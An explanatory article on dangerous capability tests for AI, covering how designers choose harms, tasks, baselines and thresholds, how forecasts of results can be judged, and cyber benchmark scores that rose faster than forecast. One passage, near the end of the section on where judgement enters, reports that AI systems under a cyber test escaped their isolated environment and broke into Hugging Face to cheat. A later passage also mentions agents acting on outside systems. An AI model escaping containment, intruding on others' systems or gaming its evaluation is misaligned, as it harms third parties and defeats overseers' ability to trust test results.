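# Dangerous capability test results that contradicted their designers' expectations

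## Dangerous capability tests and the expert judgement in them

A dangerous capability test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as attacking a computer network or producing a pathogen. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests on the companies' most capable systems. Companies publish the results in reports that accompany a new system and cite them to support claims about how much risk it carries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, lists the tests as a key component of companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

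The designers of a test choose its tasks, its comparison group, its scoring and the level of performance that counts as alarming. Some results have still contradicted what designers, outside experts or forecasters expected. Scores on cyber attack and virology tests rose sooner than forecast, and some experiments found that AI systems helped novices less than experts had predicted. These results are evidence against some critics' suspicion that test scores reflect little more than what the designers already believed.

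### Three kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test to run is a question set, which researchers usually call a benchmark. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. McCaslin and colleagues recount that when OpenAI tested its system o3 in 2025, it rewrote the questions so that o3 had to compose an answer instead of picking one, which OpenAI thought "harder and more realistic". A question set is easy to repeat on each new system, but it tests what the system can state and doesn't show what anyone could do with the answer.

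Other tests give a task to an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a command line to work through many steps on its own. A common example is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. Testers can easily check whether the agent has found the string. Designers can also build a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must chain several attacks together.

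An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people with a task. One group uses the system, another has only other resources, such as the internet, and the difference in what they achieve is the uplift. Carter Musheno (2026), in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a trial in which non-experts with an AI system had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

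### Human baselines, elicitation and thresholds

A score of 60% on a question set is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators usually compare it with a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of people on the same tasks. What the comparison shows depends heavily on who those people were. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that describe a system as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Under their standard, a company should describe how it recruited the participants, how it elicited their performance and how the test they took differed from the AI system's.

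Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully demonstrating it. A test records only performance, so a low score may mean that the system lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

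The way a test is run and scored can change its result greatly. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected examples, which he calls cherry-picked. Meta had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in one of its systems, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the system was not in fact dangerous, though Meta's reason for thinking so was wrong. Google DeepMind changed its score on a test of AI research skill from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts. Allowing more attempts can raise a score this sharply because a system that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

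A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Nobody can test continuously, so developers set a warning level below the threshold. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, they measure the gap between the two in effective computing power or in months, then look for a pass mark on their tests that corresponds to that gap.

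### Where judgement enters

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the usual testing procedure into four steps. Evaluators identify the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the system to do those tasks. If the system succeeds, this triggers an action, such as withholding the release.

Failing a proxy test is reassuring if no system could do the dangerous thing without also being able to do the proxy task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the researcher Luca Righetti with the practical version of this point, which is that a system that fails is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that answers biology questions cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a bioweapon. The score gives no evidence that the dangerous thing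 requires the proxy ability. An expert has to judge that, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that one unanticipated route to the harm would make the judgement wrong.

**Choosing the harm.** Designers can only test for harms they have thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) covered only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Two searched for wholly unforeseen risks. The review covered more than dangerous capability tests, so the proportions for those tests may differ. The choice of harm also depends on what the designers already fear. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, a set of critical notes on an AI safety forum, argues that tests for hacking track a widespread concern, while tests of whether AI can automate AI research alarm only people who already believe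 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. One reply disagreed, arguing that many sceptics would start to worry if such automation picked up.

**Choosing tasks that stand for the harm.** A test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for things such as personality that nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models and distinguishes several aspects, including content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. Other checks ask whether scores correlate with tests of similar phenomena and only with those. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or no definition at all, and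 a little under half reported no justification or evidence of validity.

The choice of task in a dangerous capability test can change how dangerous a system appears. *FUSE* (2026) compares three common stand-ins for risk. Scores for hazardous knowledge overstate the risk from a system that knows the facts but refuses to share them. Refusal rates understate it if the system gives usable instructions on the few requests it accepts. Harmfulness ratings cover only the answers the system gives. The choice of task also matters in uplift trials. The trial with the 4.7 figure used written protocols, while a 153-person trial that CSIS also cites measured laboratory work and found no statistically significant effect. The trials may have differed in other ways too, so the choice of task may not account for the whole gap.

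**Choosing the comparison group.** Uplift is measured against a comparison group. A designer may compare people who have the new system with people who have the internet, or with people who have last year's AI system. The second comparison will tend to give a smaller number if last year's system already helped. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company frameworks compare new systems with existing AI, and argues that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks because each step looks small beside the last one. It also finds that companies often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. CSIS explains why that matters with the image of a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, in staff, money and equipment, and may lack only a piece of advice, while the same advice would leave a novice far from the top.

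**Setting the threshold.** In a worked example about malicious code, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets the dangerous level at a 10% success rate at spreading through a network and causing damage. Others could defend 1% or 50%, because the figure depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that deciding how much harm is tolerable calls for democratic deliberation. Companies have conceded that their thresholds are provisional. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), described them as "our current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks". Grading the severity of harm raises similar problems. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks graded severity, and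 that only 14 of those 36 gave a principled justification for the grades.

Philosophers of science call one version of this problem inductive risk. If a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger kills many people, it is reasonable to demand less evidence before raising the alarm. The standard of proof therefore properly depends in part on a judgement about how bad each error would be. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) use this idea in *Making Intelligence* to argue that value judgements belong in the technical design of AI benchmarks, as they do in the design of IQ tests.

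According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3 in 2025. The model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and therefore still short of its threshold. It did not explain how it reached that judgement from the scores, or what scores would have changed its mind. Another reader could have concluded from the same four scores that o3 had crossed the threshold.

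McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report what results would falsify their conclusions, whether they set those conditions in advance, and whether anyone involved disagreed about the interpretation. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people who hold different theories of how AI systems work are liable to interpret the same result differently, often without stating their theory. Someone also has to decide what a high score measures when a system has cheated. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that systems in a cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

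### The false-objectivity charge

The false-objectivity charge is the claim that dangerous capability tests present their designers' prior opinions as measurements. Its roots are older than AI testing. The historian of science Theodore Porter, summarising his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), describes quantitative objectivity as the use of rules to "confine and tame the personal and subjective". He traces the appeal of such rules to a political culture that distrusts elites and, in a way, experts. Officials who decide by numbers at least appear impartial. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from this that trust in numbers may sometimes depend less on how solid they are than on the needs of the experts and clients who use them.

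Branford and Kraft are similarly suspicious of AI benchmarks. They write that benchmarks "serve an illusion of objectivity", and that their authority depends partly on hiding that they express one group's standpoint. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. This helps hide the choices behind the score.

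*Twitter thread on AI safety evals* comes closest to making the full charge. Its author regards forecasts of AI risk as basically guesses, with so many free parameters that a forecaster can get nearly any result, and thinks that in practice they often end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers". The author worries that safety tests will have the same problem, since every arbitrary choice in a test gives its designer another chance to steer the outcome. The thread's main example is a report that forecast the arrival of advanced AI from comparisons with biology, and the author thinks later events bore out the criticism. A commenter was less sure, and thought the report's more obvious fault was the logical error of treating an upper bound as a median, which is different from steering free parameters.

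Together, these arguments make a stronger charge than any one alone. Designers decide what to fear, which tasks represent it, whom to compare the system with, where to set the threshold and what a score means. Each choice has several defensible answers, and even an honest designer will tend to pick the one that fits their existing views. After five such choices, the result is nearly settled before anyone runs the test. The choices aren't visible in the published number, so officials and the public defer to it as if it were a simple measurement. On this view, the test constrains nobody's judgement, because experts who thought the system dangerous still think so and can now cite a figure, while those who thought it harmless can design their own test.

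None of these authors makes the whole charge. Porter writes about the history of quantification, and Branford and Kraft write about AI benchmarks in general, with injustice towards smaller laboratories and marginalised users as their main complaint. The thread presents the passage as a concern, not a confident conclusion. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that benchmarks free of value judgements are neither possible nor desirable, but they propose documenting the values, which would be pointless if the tests were worthless. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions behind the tests cannot currently be well justified, but still say that the tests can provide useful information. The full charge therefore combines claims from different sources, and it applies both to the test scores and to experts' interpretation of them, which can be judged separately. The evidence is better for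 the charge against interpretation. OpenAI's reading of the o3 scores fits that charge closely, but nothing in that episode suggests that anyone fixed the scores through the design of the tests.

If designers' opinions had settled a test's result in advance, the designers should have been able to predict it, at least roughly. Some of them wrote down their predictions, so this can be checked against the record. Results that surprised the designers are hard to explain if tests only reflect their opinions.

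## What counts as contradicting an expectation

Using the record of predictions to test the false-objectivity charge requires a way to tell a failed prediction from an ordinary miss. Almost every result differs a little from somebody's central guess, but a result contradicts an expectation only if the person who held that expectation had considered the result unlikely. It therefore matters who expected what, whether they wrote it down and how sure they were.

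### Whose expectation it was

The charge is against designers, so their expectations are the most relevant to it. Outside experts, forecasters and participants in public debate also have expectations about a test's results, and a result that contradicts one group's expectations can match another's.

In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, counting how many novices completed three core tasks with and without AI systems. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it: 30 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

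| | Internet only | Internet and AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The internet-only result was within two percentage points of the superforecasters' median and more than 20 points below the virologists'. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant at the 5% level, though the ranking held in more than 75% of random resamplings of the data.

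A result can contradict a group's median forecast and still match what some members expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores AI systems would reach in 2025. Their median forecast for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises from professional competitions, was 62%, and the best score was 82%. The median was too low even though half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members of the project, a forecasting group, forecast Cybench particularly well. They overpredicted progress on other tests, so their success on Cybench may partly reflect a tendency to guess high.

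Expectations from the public debate are the hardest to use because nobody in particular holds them, so anyone can pick the boldest statement and declare it refuted. Many of the statements also aren't predictions. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the report of the Active Site trial, mentions concerns that AI systems "may help novice actors" acquire dangerous laboratory skills. No single trial result could contradict that statement, because it only says that something is possible.

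### How people record expectations

Designers of an uplift trial often record an expectation incidentally, when they calculate how many participants they need. They have to assume a success rate for each group, because smaller gaps take larger samples to detect. Hong and colleagues, for instance, assumed 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI systems, based on pilot simulations. Such figures are unusually good evidence because the designers chose them before collecting the data, but they don't show how confident the designers were. Designers can also plan for the smallest gap that would matter to them, whether or not they expect it, so a reader has to check where the figures came from. The choice of statistical test can record an expectation too. Hong and colleagues registered a test that could detect only a benefit from AI, because they hypothesized one.

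Researchers can also ask people for forecasts. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website built for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Researchers post a survey that takes five to fifteen minutes, and forecasters predict the study's results without seeing one another's answers, unlike in a prediction market, where each forecaster can see what the others think.

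The wording and date of a forecast affect what a miss means. Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench forecasts were low partly because respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. If so, those respondents were predicting what companies would report as well as what AI systems could do, and they may have been wrong only about the reporting. The AI Futures Project's figures also imply that about a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. A respondent who forecast 40% before the announcement was predicting a much larger jump than one who did so afterward.

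A trend line is a more mechanical kind of expectation. Researchers fit a line to past scores and extend it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for cyber tests. They can do this without believing the line, so a result that departs from it contradicts the designers' expectations only if they had relied on the trend. A trend line is still a hard benchmark to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

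Extrapolating from past scores also takes judgement. Some respondents in the 2025 survey extrapolated from past scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, and Epoch AI noticed that different extrapolations seemed to yield different forecasts.

### Why unrecorded expectations are weak evidence

Often the only evidence of an expectation is what somebody says afterwards. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed why this is unreliable in a 1949 review of research on American soldiers in the Second World War. As Behavioral Scientist recounts, he told readers that better-educated soldiers had shown more psychoneurotic symptoms than less-educated ones, and that rural soldiers had been in better spirits than those from cities. He gave a plausible reason for each finding, then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite. Readers would also have called the true findings obvious if he had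 given those first.

Once people know a result, they easily find an explanation for it and come to believe that they expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed collecting predictions in advance, partly because researchers who have seen a result cannot truthfully report what they would have predicted. A user of the Social Science Prediction Platform describes how easily people say "we never thought that would work" after a zero or small result.

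AI may be especially prone to this problem because systems change so quickly. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini observes of his own field that people struggle to remember what they thought impossible just a few years ago. They also forget what they had wrongly thought would be easy.

Even honest people can misremember whether a result was expected. A critic who believes that tests merely confirm their designers' views will tend to remember a result as predictable, while a designer who wants the test to look like an independent measurement has a reason to remember being surprised. A dated document is better evidence of what was expected than either person's memory, even if it is only a spreadsheet of assumed success rates.

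### Level, difference, timing and kind

The simplest kind of contradiction is a score or success rate much higher or lower than predicted. The Cybench score was 20 percentage points above the median forecast. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the same respondents were almost exactly right, with a median forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, their median forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%.

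An uplift trial can also contradict a prediction of difference, meaning the size of the uplift. Level and difference can come apart. The virologists and superforecasters in the table disagreed enormously about how many novices would succeed, yet their medians imply similar gaps of 10 and 8 percentage points. (The gap between two medians need not equal the median of the gaps that individuals predicted, so the comparison is rough.)

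Whether a trial contradicts a predicted difference may depend on whether the difference is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a gap of 15 percentage points, or a success rate 2.25 times as high. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. For the gap, a standard approximation puts the upper end of the interval at about 7 points, well below 15. The data therefore contradict the predicted gap but are compatible with the predicted ratio. This is possible because so few people succeeded in either group. If only 5% of novices can do something unaided, doubling that rate adds only five points.

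A result contradicts an expectation about timing when AI systems pass some mark much earlier or later than predicted. The same result often contradicts an expectation about level too. The Cybench forecasters expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62% in about a year. At that pace, it would have reached 82% roughly nine months later than it did.

Timing is harder to assess when the milestone is a company's own risk rating, which is a judgement and not a test score. The median respondent in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and it did. This hardly contradicts the forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, though Epoch AI counts it as an underestimate.

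Finally, a test can produce a kind of result it wasn't built to record, as in the 2026 cases in which agents under test acted on real outside systems. Such a result can still contradict an assumption behind the test, for example that the agent would stay inside its simulated network. But if nobody thought to forecast the probability of such an event, the size of the surprise is a matter of opinion.

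### Measuring surprise

For the other kinds of contradiction, surprise can be measured by the probability the forecaster gave beforehand to a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. If the result x is above the median forecast, this is P(X ≥ x), where X is the uncertain result. If x is below the median, it is P(X ≤ x). The measure has to include more extreme results because the probability of any exact score, such as 45.0%, is tiny under almost every forecast.

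In an invented example, two forecasters both give a median of 30% for an AI system's score on a test. The confident forecaster is 90% sure that the score will lie between 22% and 38%, while the cautious one is 90% sure that it will lie between 5% and 55%. The system scores 45%, so both medians were 15 percentage points too low.

If each forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, 90% of it lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the median. The confident forecaster's standard deviation is then about 5 points (8 ÷ 1.645), so the result is about three standard deviations above the median. Under this forecast, a score that high or higher had about a 0.1% chance, and the result contradicts the forecaster's expectation. The cautious forecaster's standard deviation is about 15 points (25 ÷ 1.645), so the result is only one standard deviation above the median. Such a score had about a 16% chance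 under this forecast, so the result differs from the forecaster's central guess without contradicting the expectation.

Any cut-off for "unlikely" is somewhat arbitrary, but a reasonable one is the edge of the forecaster's 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews predictions that 352 AI experts made in 2016 about when AI would reach various milestones. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals by the time of the article was that AI had still not beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds.

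Forecasters did worse in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. With a 5% cut-off, this result contradicted the superforecasters' expectations but narrowly missed contradicting the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute reports milder misses on three other AI benchmarks, where superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

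Several small forecasting errors in the same direction can together contradict an expectation. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the experts' probabilities would give a combined chance of about 0.2%. But fast general progress in AI would raise all four scores together, so the combined chance is probably between 0.2% and 8.6%, the probability the experts gave the least likely outcome.

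A list of surprising test results means little without some idea of how many predictions came true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a hundred 90% intervals should expect about ten results to fall outside them, so anyone who looks for surprises will find some even if the forecasts were good.

Chance can also make a result differ from a forecast, especially when few people take part. In the internet-only group of the Active Site trial, five of 76 participants succeeded. If the true success rate had been 12%, the median forecast, the chance of five or fewer successes would still have been about 9%, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the forecast. In the group with AI systems, four of 77 succeeded. If the true rate had been the forecast 27%, a result that low would have occurred less than once in a million trials. No forecaster was certain of exactly 27%, so the real surprise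 was smaller, but this result still contradicts the forecast much more strongly than the internet-only result does.

A forecaster can avoid being contradicted by giving very wide ranges, so some scoring systems reward forecasts for being informative as well as accurate. Parry and colleagues used one such system to rank their respondents. Ranges that are too narrow may be a more common fault. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and argued from the spread of their answers that they were probably over-confident, though it was too early to grade the answers. If designers are over-confident too, some results will contradict their expectations more because their ranges were too narrow than because the results were remarkable.

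### What research on forecasting experiments finds

Forecasters make some errors so regularly that a reader can allow for them in advance. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Sixty-six of the projects had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects (the difference an intervention makes), but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

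In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists did no better, and often did worse, than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". They also tended to err by expecting interventions to work.

These findings can be reconciled, because people can be right about which interventions work best and still overestimate how well all of them work. Averaging also cancels much of the noise in individual predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. A result that contradicts a group's median forecast is therefore usually more significant than one that contradicts a single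 expert's guess.

DellaVigna and Vivalt propose correcting forecasts by shrinking the predicted effects and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. In a hypothetical case where past effects averaged half of what people forecast, a predicted uplift of 15 percentage points would shrink to 7.5. If an uplift trial then found 6 points, the result would be well below the original forecast but close to the corrected one. It would still contradict the designers' expectation, but an outsider who knew this research could have anticipated it.

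The usual bias towards large effects also changes how to read a null result. Vivalt told Behavioral Scientist that a null result, which journals tend to reject as uninteresting, could be very informative "if everybody thought it was going to be significant". In The Conversation she argues that advance forecasts would show when a null result departs from accepted wisdom. The Social Science Prediction Platform lists a study for which experts had forecast a notable increase in parents' investment in their children, but which found no evidence of one. For a null result to contradict a forecast, the trial must be large enough to detect the expected effect, since a small trial will often miss a real one.

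This research applies much less to test scores, because a benchmark score is not a treatment effect. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI scores but overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People therefore don't expect too much of every technology, and no single correction will fit both benchmark scores and uplift trials.

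Even within uplift trials, the bias explains only some of the errors. Hong and colleagues say their unexpectedly low completion rates are consistent with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding. That finding fits forecasters' overestimate of the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why they also overestimated how well the novices with only the internet would do, since that group received no treatment.

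## Cyber tests whose scores rose sooner than forecast

In several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, AI systems did better on cyber tests than forecast. People who forecast the results of social science experiments tend to make the opposite error and expect effects that are too large. AI systems scored higher on the Cybench exercises than most respondents to a large survey had guessed. They then improved faster than a trend that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had fitted to its own results, and later solved a simulated network that AISI had expected to remain unsolved through 2026. Different people held these expectations, some much more firmly than others, so the three results aren't equally strong evidence against the false-objectivity charge.

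### Cybench and the 2025 survey

Capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver exploits a deliberate flaw to reach a hidden string of text, began as competitions for security specialists. They suit AI testing partly because there are records of how long people took to solve them in competition.

Cybench, introduced in *Cybench* (2024), consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. An AI agent's score is the share of tasks it solves, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the fastest human team needed two minutes for one task and almost 25 hours for another.

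These three researchers also created the survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The website AI Digest ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and recruited respondents mainly on the social network X and through its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. The survey therefore shows what a fairly junior group of people who follow AI expected, and is weak evidence of what Cybench's designers expected.

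The survey covered five benchmarks, and respondents could also give 80% intervals for their forecasts.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
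| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where it was too low by eight of the 40 tasks. Among the other four benchmarks, it was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasters did not generally underestimate AI.

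The two near-perfect forecasts were slightly less accurate than they look. Epoch AI notes that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out. The RE-Bench result comes from one system, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another system might have scored higher.

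Of the 130 respondents who gave a valid 80% interval for Cybench, 91 included the actual score of 82%. If a result counts as contradicting a forecast only when it falls outside a 90% interval, the score contradicted at most 39 of the 130 forecasts, and probably fewer, because 90% intervals would have been wider. The 39 misses don't prove that the group was over-confident, because everyone was forecasting the same number and one unusual outcome could make many of them wrong at once. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires.

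Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that some expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Some also pointed to how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend, without making clear how they turned that difficulty into a number.

The survey materials also contained a mistake that would have lowered forecasts. They gave 35% as the best score so far, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated figure may explain up to half of the miss. This calculation is rough because the two scores may have come from different test set-ups. By May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues already saw signs that the forecast might be too low.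 On OpenAI's own set of professional capture-the-flag tasks, o1 had scored 23%, o3 58% and a newer system, Deep Research, 70%.

The Cybench result is still some evidence against the false-objectivity charge. The designers chose the 40 tasks in August 2024, well before companies released the systems that scored highest in 2025, so they could not have picked tasks to produce a score of 82%. Systems may have learned from published solutions to the competition tasks, which would make the score a worse measure of hacking ability, but it still wouldn't reflect the designers' beliefs.

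### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

A Cybench score counts a two-minute task and a 25-hour task equally. A time horizon accounts for the difference. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used this method for software tasks, and AISI adopted it for cyber security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains the calculation.

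AISI starts with a collection of self-contained tasks that each require a system to find and exploit a security weakness. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports 96 tasks in the full collection, at four difficulty levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

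An AI agent then attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and the budget limits how long the agent can keep working. AISI fits a curve to the results that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. In its usual form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)),

where t is the human time, a reflects how capable the agent is, and b is how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which P(t) = 0.8, which works out as log₂ t = (a − 1.39)/b.

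For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic system from 2025, AISI obtained an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If b were 1 (an invented value), the same curve would give a horizon of 42 minutes at 50% success. AISI limits its claim to tasks similar to those in its collection, so a 16-minute horizon does not mean that the agent can do everything an expert does in 16 minutes. AISI also notes that AI systems fail at some things people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

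To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the most capable systems at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months. In six months, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. After a year, it would reach about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

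Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied. AISI reported these results in May 2026 and said it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's later estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time is consistent with its earlier 8-month figure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls the 8-month figure "an estimated upper bound", which means that progress could be faster. The report also says it should not be treated as a forecast, and AISI later wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". News coverage nonetheless presented the results as a failed prediction. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) opened by reporting that AI cyber capability was improving "faster than expected".

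The two estimates also cover different periods. The 8-month figure covers progress since early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only progress since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from leaving out the slower early years. The research firm Lyptus Research found a similar difference within a single study, estimating a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026).

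A faster estimate was also available before AISI made its slower one. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes June 2025 measurements that combined five benchmarks and gave a doubling time of roughly 5 months. The work had clear limitations, including a single attempt at each task, but anyone who knew of it would not have been surprised by AISI's February revision.

The scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to explain away because they exceeded a fairly stable trend. When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out each system in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. AISI also used the same token budget to measure the trend and the new scores, so the budget did not cause the excess.

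Still, this is weaker evidence of a contradicted expectation than the Cybench survey. AISI gave no probabilities, so no one can calculate how unlikely the new scores seemed beforehand. It describes the February estimate as internal, so outsiders have to take its word for the date. But AISI says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare. An official who had read the fitted curve as a forecast, and planned for a doubling every eight months, would have had good reason to be surprised.

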